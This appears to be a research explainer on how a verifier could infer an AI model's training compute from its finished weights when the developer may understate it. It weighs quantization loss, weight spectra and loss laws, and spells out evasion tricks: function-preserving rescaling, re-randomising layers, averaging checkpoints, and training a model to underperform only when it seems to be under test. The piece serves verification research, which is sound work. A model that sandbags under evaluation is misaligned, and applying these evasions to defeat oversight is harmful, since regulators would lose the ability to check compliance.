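# Estimating training compute from several signatures in a finished model when its developer may be evading the test

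## Training compute, finished weights and a developer who knows the test

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used to train an AI model. A language model starts out as billions of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The finished file of weights does not record how long training lasted, but training leaves traces in it. Researchers can measure some of these traces, such as how much rounding the weights worsens the model's performance, how the eigenvalues of its weight matrices are spread out, how well it predicts different kinds of text, and how it scores on benchmarks. A signature is a measurable property like these that varies with training compute. A joint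 estimator is a rule that combines several signatures into one estimate of training compute.

Estimates of training compute matter because laws and proposed treaties now impose duties, and in one proposal outright bans, based on how much compute was used to train a model. A developer who wants to avoid those duties has a reason to understate that amount.

### Thresholds that rest on the developer's own count

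Regulators chose compute partly because they can set a limit on it before a model exists. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP in advance, and that number roughly tracks capability. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, concedes that a limit on capabilities would be better, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold came in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

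The European Union's AI Act has the most developed scheme in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider estimates its own compute before the large pre-training run begins, and notifies the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. It may use any method, provided that, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe one method that multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved, and another that counts operations from the model's architecture and the quantity of training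 data. The first requires chip-hours and the second requires the number of training tokens, both of which are recorded in the provider's own logs.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand technical documents and order corrections, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai. Its evaluation unit is small for the job, with 36 people by the count in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU also amended the Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards,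 and the changes it describes mostly postpone rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ figure itself by delegated act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Here too, the developer calculates the total, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

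*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, sets much lower limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10²³, and put every run above 10²² under international monitoring. No state has adopted it, and its drafters say that the political will does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same numbers. A party would report its estimated FLOP before each monitored run, and inspectors would also monitor the chips. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility.

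That limit on unmonitored clusters is meant to make large training runs slow. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit is easier to evade with a hidden cluster of middling size. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 chips. If they miss it, the trained model may be the main physical evidence of the violation. The draft entitles the international body to ask for the final weights of any declared run, so it could at least compare the weights with the declaration. Anyone could make the same comparison for models that developers publish for download.

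### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The standard formula for training compute follows from counting the work that one weight does. Take a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. Multiplying one token's vector by it takes mn multiplications and about as many additions, so 2 FLOP per weight. That is the forward pass. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, and this needs two more products of the same size: one carries the error signal back to the previous layer, the other gives the correction to the matrix itself. They add 4 FLOP per weight. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

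C ≈ 6ND.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a widely used database of AI models, reaches the same result by doubling the number of connections in the network and then tripling to account for the backward pass. D counts a token each time the model reads it, so a text read twice counts twice. The formula ignores the part of attention whose compute per token grows with context length. For a standard transformer of width d reading n tokens at a time, that part adds roughly n/(12d) of the formula's total, which is a sixth for a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens.

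Two unnamed models among the worked examples of the European Commission show why the file alone does not settle the matter. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP.

The other has only 0.6 billion parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 0.6×10⁹ × 36×10¹² ≈ 1.3×10²³ FLOP.

The model with a file one-sixth the size used 1.7 times as much compute. Anyone who holds the weights can find the parameter count, N, by counting the numbers in the file. The file doesn't list the number of training tokens, D, so the estimator has to infer it from how training changed the weights. Compute, C, is proportional to D once N is known, so if the estimate of D is off by a factor of two, the estimate of C is too.

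The EU expects providers to estimate training compute to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate, even when they have published details to work from. In its database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of three of the true value nine times in ten, and "speculative" if that factor is about 31. By that standard, a method that estimated compute from weights to within a factor of three would be respectable. It could expose a developer who used ten times the declared compute, but would be nearly useless for detecting one who used 50% more than declared.

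### What the formula leaves out

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, so only some of the model's parameters are used for that token. N must count only these active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active per token, and its developer reports 14.8 trillion training tokens. The active count gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, in line with the 3×10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. The total count gives 6×10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high and well over the EU line. A verifier can usually avoid this error by checking the number of active blocks in the configuration that comes with the weights.

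Reinforcement learning is harder to handle. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and training rewards the good ones. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2N operations, and learning from it takes another 6N. If the developer discards some attempts, the compute spent on them leaves no trace in the weights, but it still counts legally. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 belongs in the total. If the samples are equally long and the same model writes them, generation takes 200N operations for each token of sample length, while training takes only 60N. Even an estimator that recovered the ten training samples perfectly would therefore find less than a quarter of the legal total.

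Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can make a model more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute that trained the stronger model need not count. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model with 1.04 billion parameters, trained on 237 billion tokens, with distillation and reinforcement learning added. It scores 94% on the 2026 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, at a reported 1.71×10²¹ FLOP, which is one to three orders of magnitude less than models with similar scores. (6ND for its pre-training alone is about 1.5×10²¹.) A test that inferred compute from the AIME score would wrongly flag this model as a gross violation.

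Merging causes a smaller discrepancy. A developer can average the weights of several training runs into one file, as Prignano and colleagues did with three short runs. The EU total then includes the compute from all the runs, though only one set of weights remains.

Only part of the training compute that counts toward the legal total leaves a mark on the weights. An estimator based on the weights can at best measure that part directly and infer the rest. It must also account for nuisance variables, which are factors other than training compute that change a signature, such as data quality or the learning-rate decay schedule.

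### The contest

Picture a developer with a dense model of 70 billion parameters. Such a model crosses the EU line at about 24 trillion tokens. The developer trained it on 48 trillion, or 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and declares 12 trillion, or 5×10²⁴. The verifier holds the final weights and the declaration. It has no trustworthy logs, intermediate checkpoints or chip records; where those exist they offer a separate way to check, but a developer who lies about the total has every reason to withhold or forge them. (Holding the weights is itself an assumption. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code, and does not mention weights by name.)

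Before handing the model over, the developer may alter it. Write W for the trained weights, a(W) for the altered ones, Ĉ for the verifier's estimate and τ for the highest estimate that the verifier will accept as consistent with the declaration. The evader looks for the cheapest alteration such that

Ĉ(a(W)) ≤ τ,

and goes ahead if the price is lower than V, the value of the violation. That price is the evasion cost. It includes extra computation, lost capability and any added risk that someone detects the violation by other means. A test can therefore do its work without being unbeatable, provided that it pushes the evasion cost above V for most of those who would otherwise cheat.

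Alterations differ greatly in how much work they take and how much they damage the model. In the attention layers of a standard transformer, an evader can multiply one matrix (the value projection) by ten and divide the next (the output projection) by ten. This function-preserving change takes almost no work and leaves the outputs the same apart from rounding, but the eigenvalues of WᵀW rise a hundredfold for the first matrix and fall a hundredfold for the second. Such uniform rescaling would defeat a signature that depends on the raw size of the eigenvalues, but not one that depends only on the shape of their distribution. Making the model less capable in order to lower its benchmark scores destroys much of its value to the developer, although a developer can instead train it to underperform only when it appears to be under test. Evasion can also start earlier, when the developer chooses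 an optimiser or a learning-rate schedule with the signature in mind.

A static evader either does not know the test or does not tailor the model to it. Such a developer might round the weights or fine-tune the model for ordinary commercial reasons and shift a signature by accident. An adaptive evader knows which signatures the verifier measures and how the verifier combines them, so it can run the estimator privately and adjust the model until the model passes. Verifiers should plan for adaptive evaders, because states that sign a treaty will want to know how the other side judges their models, and companies facing large fines will demand the same in court. A good result against static evaders shows that the signatures carry information about compute, but it does not show that they still will when a developer is working against the test.

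### Combining signals and counting errors

A joint estimator combines its signals using a fusion rule, and the choice of rule determines what a developer must do to evade the test. In an invented example, a model was trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵. Four signatures each give an estimate of the training compute, written as a base-10 logarithm, so the threshold is 25.

| Four estimates (log₁₀ FLOP) | Mean | Median | Alarm if any exceeds 25 |
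|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched: 25.4, 25.6, 25.3, 25.7 | 25.5, flagged | 25.5, flagged | flagged |
| One pushed down: 22.0, 25.6, 25.3, 25.7 | 24.65, passes | 25.45, flagged | flagged |
| Two pushed down: 22.0, 24.0, 25.3, 25.7 | 24.25, passes | 24.65, passes | flagged |

If the test averages the four signals, an evader can clear the model by badly corrupting one, and will pick the easiest. If the test uses the median, the evader must corrupt two. If it flags a model whenever any signal is high, the evader must lower all four, but the test also accuses more honest developers.

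A test's false positive rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. If each of four signals wrongly flags 5% of honest models, and the errors are independent, a rule that flags a model when any signal does will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of honest models. To bring the total back to 5%, the verifier must cut each signal's rate to about 1.3%, which means raising each alarm threshold and giving violators more room to stay below it. If the errors are correlated, say because one unusual data mixture disturbs three signatures together, the total rises less, but the four signals also provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

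A second common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a test scores a random violator's model above a random honest developer's, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the score is estimated compute divided by declared compute. Four honest developers' models score 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6, and three violators' models score 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1. The violator's model scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. An alarm threshold of 1.3 flags all three violators and one of the four honest developers. Raising it to 1.8 avoids flagging any honest developer but misses one violator. The AUROC is the same for both thresholds, so a regulator can't use it to choose between them. It can also fall when violators adapt to the test. If all three adjust their models to score 1.0, their models score higher in only six of the twelve pairs and the AUROC drops to 0.5,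 even though the test and the honest developers' models are unchanged.

Verifiers also have few models near the legal thresholds to calibrate on. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, and the developers of many large models do not publish their compute. Even if a test flagged none of 30 honest models of known compute, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 10%, by the usual 95% bound, so the result would be too weak to justify a fine of 3% of turnover.

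### What nobody seems to have tested

There appears to be no published estimator that combines quantization loss, weight spectra, loss profiles and capability level and has been tested against a developer who adapts to evade it. This claim is tentative because the relevant work is scattered across several fields. The closest practice is probably that of Epoch AI, which infers the training compute of models whose developers don't disclose it from their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models of known compute, then uses the curves to estimate the other model's compute. This method combines many measurements, but all of them measure capability, and the developers were keeping their compute private without trying to distort the estimate.

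There is evidence on each signature separately. There is also a long record from other fields of engineers combining several detectors and informed attackers then trying to defeat the combination. The cases include manipulated photographs, forged fingerprints, malware, altered language models and disguised GPU workloads. They are an imperfect guide here because the resources needed for each attempt differ so much. Someone doctoring a photograph can try thousands of variants with almost no effort. A developer who has to retrain a large model to change a signature needs a lot of computation for every attempt, but one who can change it by rescaling two matrices can try variants about as easily as the photo forger.

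## Quantization loss and weight spectra as evidence of training length

A verifier might be able to estimate the missing token count, D, from the model's weights, using quantization loss and the weight spectrum instead of benchmark scores. Computing the spectrum requires only the weight file, while measuring quantization loss also requires some ordinary text.

### What rounding does to a trained model

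Developers usually store weights as 16-bit numbers. Post-training quantization converts a trained model's weights to 8, 4 or even 3 bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. The simplest method splits the weights into small groups, finds the largest absolute value in each group and rounds every weight to an evenly spaced grid. With 4 bits, the grid has seven steps between zero and the largest value. If that value is 0.70, the spacing is 0.10, and weights of 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 become 0.3, −0.1 and 0. An outlier of 2.8 in the group would stretch the spacing to 0.40 and round the same weights to 0.4, 0 and 0. GPTQ, the method used in most of the experiments below, runs sample text through the model and picks rounded values that change each layer's output as little as possible.

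Quantization loss, δ, is the rise in the model's prediction error after rounding. Near the end of training, the error as a function of the weights is roughly a bowl with the final weights at the bottom. Rounding moves the model a short way up the side. If the rounding errors are independent and the grid has spacing s, each has variance s²/12, and the average rise is about

δ ≈ (s²/24) · tr(H).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature along every weight. Rounding to the same grid therefore raises the error more for a model at a sharply curved minimum than for a model at a flatter one. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) finds that rounding disturbs trained and random weights almost equally. The trained network tolerates rounding better because the error each layer adds tends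 to oppose the error from earlier layers.

### Two laws from 2024

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tied quantization loss to training length. They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the finished weights to P bits and fitted

δ = C_T · (D^γD / N^γN) · exp(−P/γpost).

The fit accounts for 97% of the variance in the points it was fitted to. Its dependence on P agrees with the bowl picture. Going from 4 bits to 3 widens the spacing from a seventh to a third of the largest weight. This should multiply δ by (7/3)², or 5.4, which matches the fitted factor per bit.

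A verifier knows N, chooses P and measures δ, so it can solve for D:

D = [(δ/C_T) · N^γN · exp(P/γpost)]^(1/γD).

The fitted exponents are γD = 0.5068 and γN = 0.3439. Since 1/γD is 1.97, the estimate of D grows almost as the square of δ. A 10% overestimate of δ makes D 21% too high, and an error of a factor of two in δ becomes a factor of 3.9 in D. To match Epoch AI's "confident" grade, a factor of three, the verifier would need to know δ to within a factor of about 1.7. To meet the EU's 30% margin, the verifier would need to know it to within 14%.

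The developer with the 70-billion-parameter model trained it on 48 trillion tokens and declared 12 trillion. Under this law, the model's quantization loss is 4^0.5068, or 2.0, times what the declaration implies. This test provides no other evidence of the false declaration, so anything else that halves δ would hide it, and a difference in the constant C_T alone could be enough. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend heavily on architecture and data and are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, so the verifier would have to calibrate on models much like the one in dispute.

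Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found nearly the same dependence on D in different models. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. From more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, of 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion tokens, they obtained

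δ = 0.017 · D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 · P^5.4967).

They also proposed using quantization loss to measure how fully a developer has trained a model, which is very close to what a verifier wants. But their own figures differ widely. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the formula reaches δ = 0.2 at about 10 trillion tokens, while a table of predictions in the same paper gives 17 trillion.

Their explanation for the trend is that weights move a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, so rounding a late checkpoint pushes its weights outside the range they have recently occupied. But this movement depends on the size of the training steps as well as the length of training.

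### The learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate sets the size of those steps. Developers lower it towards the end of a run because small steps let the model settle. In a cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually over the whole run, so a checkpoint trained on more tokens also has a lower rate, and their effects are hard to separate. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the rate stays constant for most of the run and then drops quickly.

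*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) used that difference. It quantized hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a constant learning rate and a late decay. Its quantization loss rose early and then stayed roughly level for about ten trillion tokens, whereas the 2024 laws predict that it would more than triple between one and ten trillion. When the decay began, the loss rose sharply, by much more than at any earlier point. The OLMo 2 models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, were trained with a cosine schedule followed by a short, steep decay. Their loss rose slowly during the first phase and sharply in the second.

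Public training runs differ in many ways, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens and started separate decays from different points along the way, the earliest at 12 billion tokens. All the branches ended with comparable quantization loss, although a tenfold range in tokens should have produced a threefold spread. The branches cover roughly 60 to 600 tokens per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter developer's declared and true totals come to 171 and 686 tokens per parameter. If large models behave like this small one, quantization loss would barely distinguish the declared total from the true one when the schedule ends in a short decay.

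Curvature likely explains how the learning rate affects quantization loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) states that gradient descent tends to hold the largest curvature of the error surface near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If the curvature were higher, steps at that rate would overshoot. Halving η lets the model settle where the curvature is twice as high, so rounding the weights increases the error more. Measurements by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues fit this account. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose as the rate decayed. Models trained with a higher peak rate also had lower quantization loss, even when their error before rounding was similar.

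Curvature cannot fully explain quantization loss. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes models that collapse at 4 bits even though their largest curvature is close to zero. The bowl approximation holds only for small changes to the weights, and rounding to a coarse 4-bit grid can make large ones. A verifier who measures curvature to correct for the schedule would therefore correct for it imperfectly.

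### What is left once the schedule is known

Quantization loss still depends somewhat on training length. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment with cosine schedules, longer runs ended with higher quantization loss, although the peak learning rate and the shape of the schedule mattered more. With a constant learning rate and late decay, quantization loss still grew somewhat with training tokens in a 70-million-parameter model, but not in the 160-million-parameter model. Kumar and colleagues had replaced their cosine schedule with a linear decay on a 30-million-parameter model and still saw quantization loss rise with training length. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports experiments that add random noise of fixed size to the weights instead of rounding them. Among models that share their other settings, the damage grows steadily with the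 number of pre-training tokens.

If a verifier knew the learning-rate schedule and its peak, the weight decay and the optimiser, and had reference models with the same settings, quantization loss could carry some information about D. It would be most useful for small models trained on a great many tokens per parameter. But the final weights do not record the schedule, so the verifier would have to get it from the developer, whose word is in doubt. Reference models are also a problem, because training one at full size on the declared 12 trillion tokens would take 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

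An evader wants δ to be low, and there are several cheap ways to lower it:

- **Averaging weights.** The larger OLMo 2 models are averages of several decayed runs, and each average has a lower quantization loss than any of the runs that went into it. The released SmolLM3 is also a blend of two checkpoints, with a lower loss than either.
- **Skipping the decay.** Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged recent checkpoints from a run at a constant rate. At 3 bits the result beat every decayed model. At full precision it was somewhat worse, so an evader who took this route would give up a little capability.
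- **Flattening the bowl.** Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also perform well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that using it only during the final decay keeps much of the benefit and adds negligible compute.
- **Training in low precision.** Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with coarser numbers lose less when someone rounds them afterwards.

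Honest developers do all of these things because they want models that are cheap to run. A low quantization loss is therefore not evidence of evasion, and a static evader may hide a long run without meaning to. Conversely, a developer who trained for as long as declared but let the learning rate fall steeply to zero would have a high quantization loss and could easily be mistaken for a violator.

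Later training makes quantization loss even less reliable as evidence of training length. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents lowered quantization loss, a stage of reasoning data raised it sharply, and instruction tuning brought it down again. A verifier who receives only the final model can measure only the combined effect of these changes.

### Weight spectra and the tail exponent

The second signature, the weight spectrum, can be computed from the weights alone, without rounding them or running the model on text. For a weight matrix W, the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW are the squares of the factors by which W stretches its inputs along different directions. Before training, W is random and the eigenvalues fall in a limited range; in a large square matrix, almost none exceed four times their mean. Training strengthens some directions, producing a long tail of large eigenvalues beyond that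 range.

Researchers often describe that tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^−α. With α = 3, doubling λ cuts the density by a factor of eight, and with α = 2 by a factor of four, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The usual estimate takes the n eigenvalues above a cutoff λ_min and computes

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, holds that heavy tails mark well-trained layers. Preen and Smith (2026) summarise its six phases in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. A layer starts out random. A few eigenvalues then leak out of the band and become separate spikes, the band decays, and the whole spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. Finally, with too much regularisation, the layer collapses onto a few directions. Preen and Smith consider a layer healthy if its α is between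 2 and 4, and under-trained if it is higher. Other accounts extend the healthy range to 6.

If layers pass through these phases in order, α could roughly indicate how long a model was trained. However, the theory is about quality, and there seems to be no fitted law for estimating D from α like the quantization laws for estimating it from δ.

### Changing the weights without changing the model

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) criticize the whole family of spectral measures. They begin with a proof about uniform rescaling, which leaves the output of a two-layer network W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) unchanged, just as it does for attention's value and output projections. (ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.) Multiplying W₁ by any positive number b and dividing W₂ by b scales their eigenvalues by b² and 1/b² respectively. A measure based on the size of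 the eigenvalues, such as their sum or maximum, can therefore take any positive value in a given layer. Rescaling doesn't change the exponent α, because its estimate uses only ratios of eigenvalues.

The paper adds that averaging over both layers leads to the same conclusion. This is true of the sums and maxima, but not of the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. One layer gains 2 ln b and the other loses 2 ln b, so the average doesn't change. In a transformer, however, the evader can shrink some matrices without enlarging any others. Each block normalises its input and multiplies every channel by a learned gain. Multiplying all the gains by ten and dividing by ten the matrices that take the scaled channels as input shrinks those matrices and leaves the function unchanged.

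The evader can also use the gains to change α. If they multiply each channel's gain by a different number and divide the matching column of the next matrix by the same number, the outputs are again unchanged, but the relative sizes of the columns change, and so does the shape of the spectrum. Engineers already rescale channels this way to make models easier to quantize, so a single change that preserves the model's outputs can shift both α and quantization loss.

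A verifier can undo exact symmetries of this kind. It can multiply every gain into the matrix that follows before computing a spectrum, and it can use the product of the value and output projections, in which the evader's factors cancel. This defence works only if the verifier knows which symmetry to undo and the change preserves the function exactly.

The experiments in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* use changes that preserve it approximately. Some layers matter surprisingly little to a trained network. Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time with fresh random numbers from the distribution used to initialise them, then remeasured accuracy and α. The table gives results for one type of layer in each model. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

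| Model | Layer replaced | Accuracy before and after | Mean α of intact model | Mean α of replaced layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | attention input | 43.9% → 43.6% | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-2 | attention input | 39.1% → 36.5% | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Pythia-1B | attention input | 47.7% → 41.6% | 4.8 | 33.6 |
| ViT (images) | attention input | 79.1% → 77.8% | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| ResNet34 (images) | second convolution in a block | 73.3% → 36.4% | 3.4 | 23.9 |

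In GPT-2 Large, a layer can go from looking well trained to looking untrained with almost no loss in performance, and an evader would want the higher α that this change produces. A ruined layer can also look well trained. In small digit-recognition networks, replacing any layer's weights with random numbers cut accuracy to about chance, yet some of the replaced layers still had an α near 5. About 17% of random, untrained matrices of the same size had an α between 2 and 6 by chance. When the researchers used that range to predict which replacements a model would tolerate, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.69 across the five models for which they could compute it.

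This is weaker evidence that evasion works than it first appears. Replacing a single layer lowered Pythia-1B's accuracy by six points, which is a substantial loss. The experiments also changed only one layer at a time, while an estimator would normally pool all of them. GPT-2 Large has 144 large matrices in its 36 blocks, so replacing one raises the average α by about 0.13. Raising the average from 4 to 6 would take about fifteen replacements, and their combined effect on accuracy is unknown. Fifteen replacements would barely change the median, which a verifier could use instead. The verifier might also spot the replaced matrices, since an α of 23 stands out among neighbours near 4.

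In another experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of every layer before training and let training change only the singular vectors. Networks with α held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 performed equally well, so a heavy tail is not necessary for learning. But they reached only about 90% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 97% for ordinary training, or roughly three times as many mistakes. An evader who fixed the spectrum in advance by this method would lose a lot of accuracy, at least on this small task.

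### A theory of why heavy tails predict quality

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, published a month earlier, defend the link between spectra and quality. They start from the marginal likelihood, a statistical measure of how well a network's internal features account for its training data. Under certain assumptions, they show, one can calculate it from the final layer's weights alone, up to terms that cancel when comparing models trained on the same data. With the best choice of one free parameter, their score comes down to

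½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

plus a constant, and a lower score should mean a better model. Because the score is a ratio, uniform rescaling leaves it alone.

The score had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy across a large set of image models, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 397 billion parameters. Neither language-model correlation passes the usual 5% test, which requires a size of about 0.89 with six models. The Pythia models also all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them can't show whether the score tracks training length.

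The results within single runs are more relevant to a verifier. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, a parameter that makes the tail heavier rose as training went on, and the score tracked test error with correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. This is some evidence that the spectrum may indicate training length. However, any two quantities that drift steadily through a run will correlate strongly, and the researchers set the free parameter knowing which checkpoint had the lowest test error. A verifier with one finished model has neither the earlier checkpoints nor that knowledge. The derivation also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which is generally not true of large language models. The score failed for vision transformers and for models that use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

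The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wilson and colleagues show a correlation among models that developers trained in ordinary ways. Mason-Williams and colleagues show that the spectrum can change while the model stays nearly the same, so the spectrum cannot be what makes the model good. A correlation may be enough for a verifier facing a static evader. An adaptive evader can look for ways to break it, and could start by re-randomising layers, as was done to GPT-2 Large.

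### Shared causes of error

Learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of every weight towards zero) affect weight spectra as well as quantization loss. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) reports that with AdamW, a common optimiser, the singular values scale with the square root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, while the shape of their distribution hardly changes. Doubling the weight decay should therefore roughly halve the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also lowers quantization loss, though less than a higher learning rate does.

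The learning rate also affects both signatures. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, a higher rate widens the gap between the largest and the median singular value, up to a point where the trend reverses. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) tend to push layers towards heavier tails. The choice of optimiser matters as well. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that a measure of outliers did not explain the differences in quantization loss, because it looks at layers in isolation and misses how errors build up through the network. A verifier therefore cannot correct for the optimiser just by inspecting each layer for extreme values.

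A joint estimator that treated δ and α as independent evidence would be overconfident, by an amount that depends on the direction of the errors. A higher learning rate lowers quantization loss, which makes a run look shorter. If it also makes the tails heavier, α will make the same run look longer, and the verifier could tell from the disagreement that the schedule was unusual. If it leaves the tails unchanged or thins them, the verifier gets no such warning. To find out which happens, researchers would need to measure both signatures on a set of models with known token counts and deliberately varied schedules. No such experiment appears to have been published.

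## Token losses and benchmark scores as evidence of compute

Developers pay for training compute because it makes a model better at predicting text and at useful tasks. A verifier can measure both by running the model. The usual measure of prediction is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over a text and expressed in nats. A loss of 1.93 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14.5%.

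### Solving the loss law for training tokens

Loss falls in a regular way as training grows. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted what is now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as parameters and training tokens increase. A verifier who measures L and counts N can solve for D:

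D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β).

The 2022 constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted them again. The original optimiser had stopped too early, because the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the fit worse still. The corrected law is

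L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The correction matters to a verifier because it makes late training even harder to see:

| Increase in training tokens | Fall in loss, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 trillion | 0.028 nats | 0.019 nats |
| 10 to 20 trillion | 0.015 nats | 0.008 nats |
| 12 to 48 trillion | 0.025 nats | 0.014 nats |

The last row covers the developer who declared 12 trillion tokens for its 70-billion-parameter model but used 48 trillion. The corrected law gives a loss of 1.933 for the declared run and 1.919 for the true one. Training on four times as many tokens therefore raised the typical probability of the correct token by 1.4% in relative terms.

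Anything else that lowers the loss by 0.014 nats would make an honest developer's model look like this violator's. Memorising 1% of the test text, for example, lowers a model's average loss by about 0.019 nats. At 48 trillion tokens the data term, B/D^β, is only 0.021 nats, so if the measured loss is too low by that much, the denominator reaches zero and the estimate of D is infinite. Many current models are in this flat part of the curve. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, at 36 trillion tokens, which is 4,500 per parameter. Under the corrected law, about 20 per parameter makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. The last doubling of Qwen3-8B's data would have lowered its loss by about 0.007 nats.

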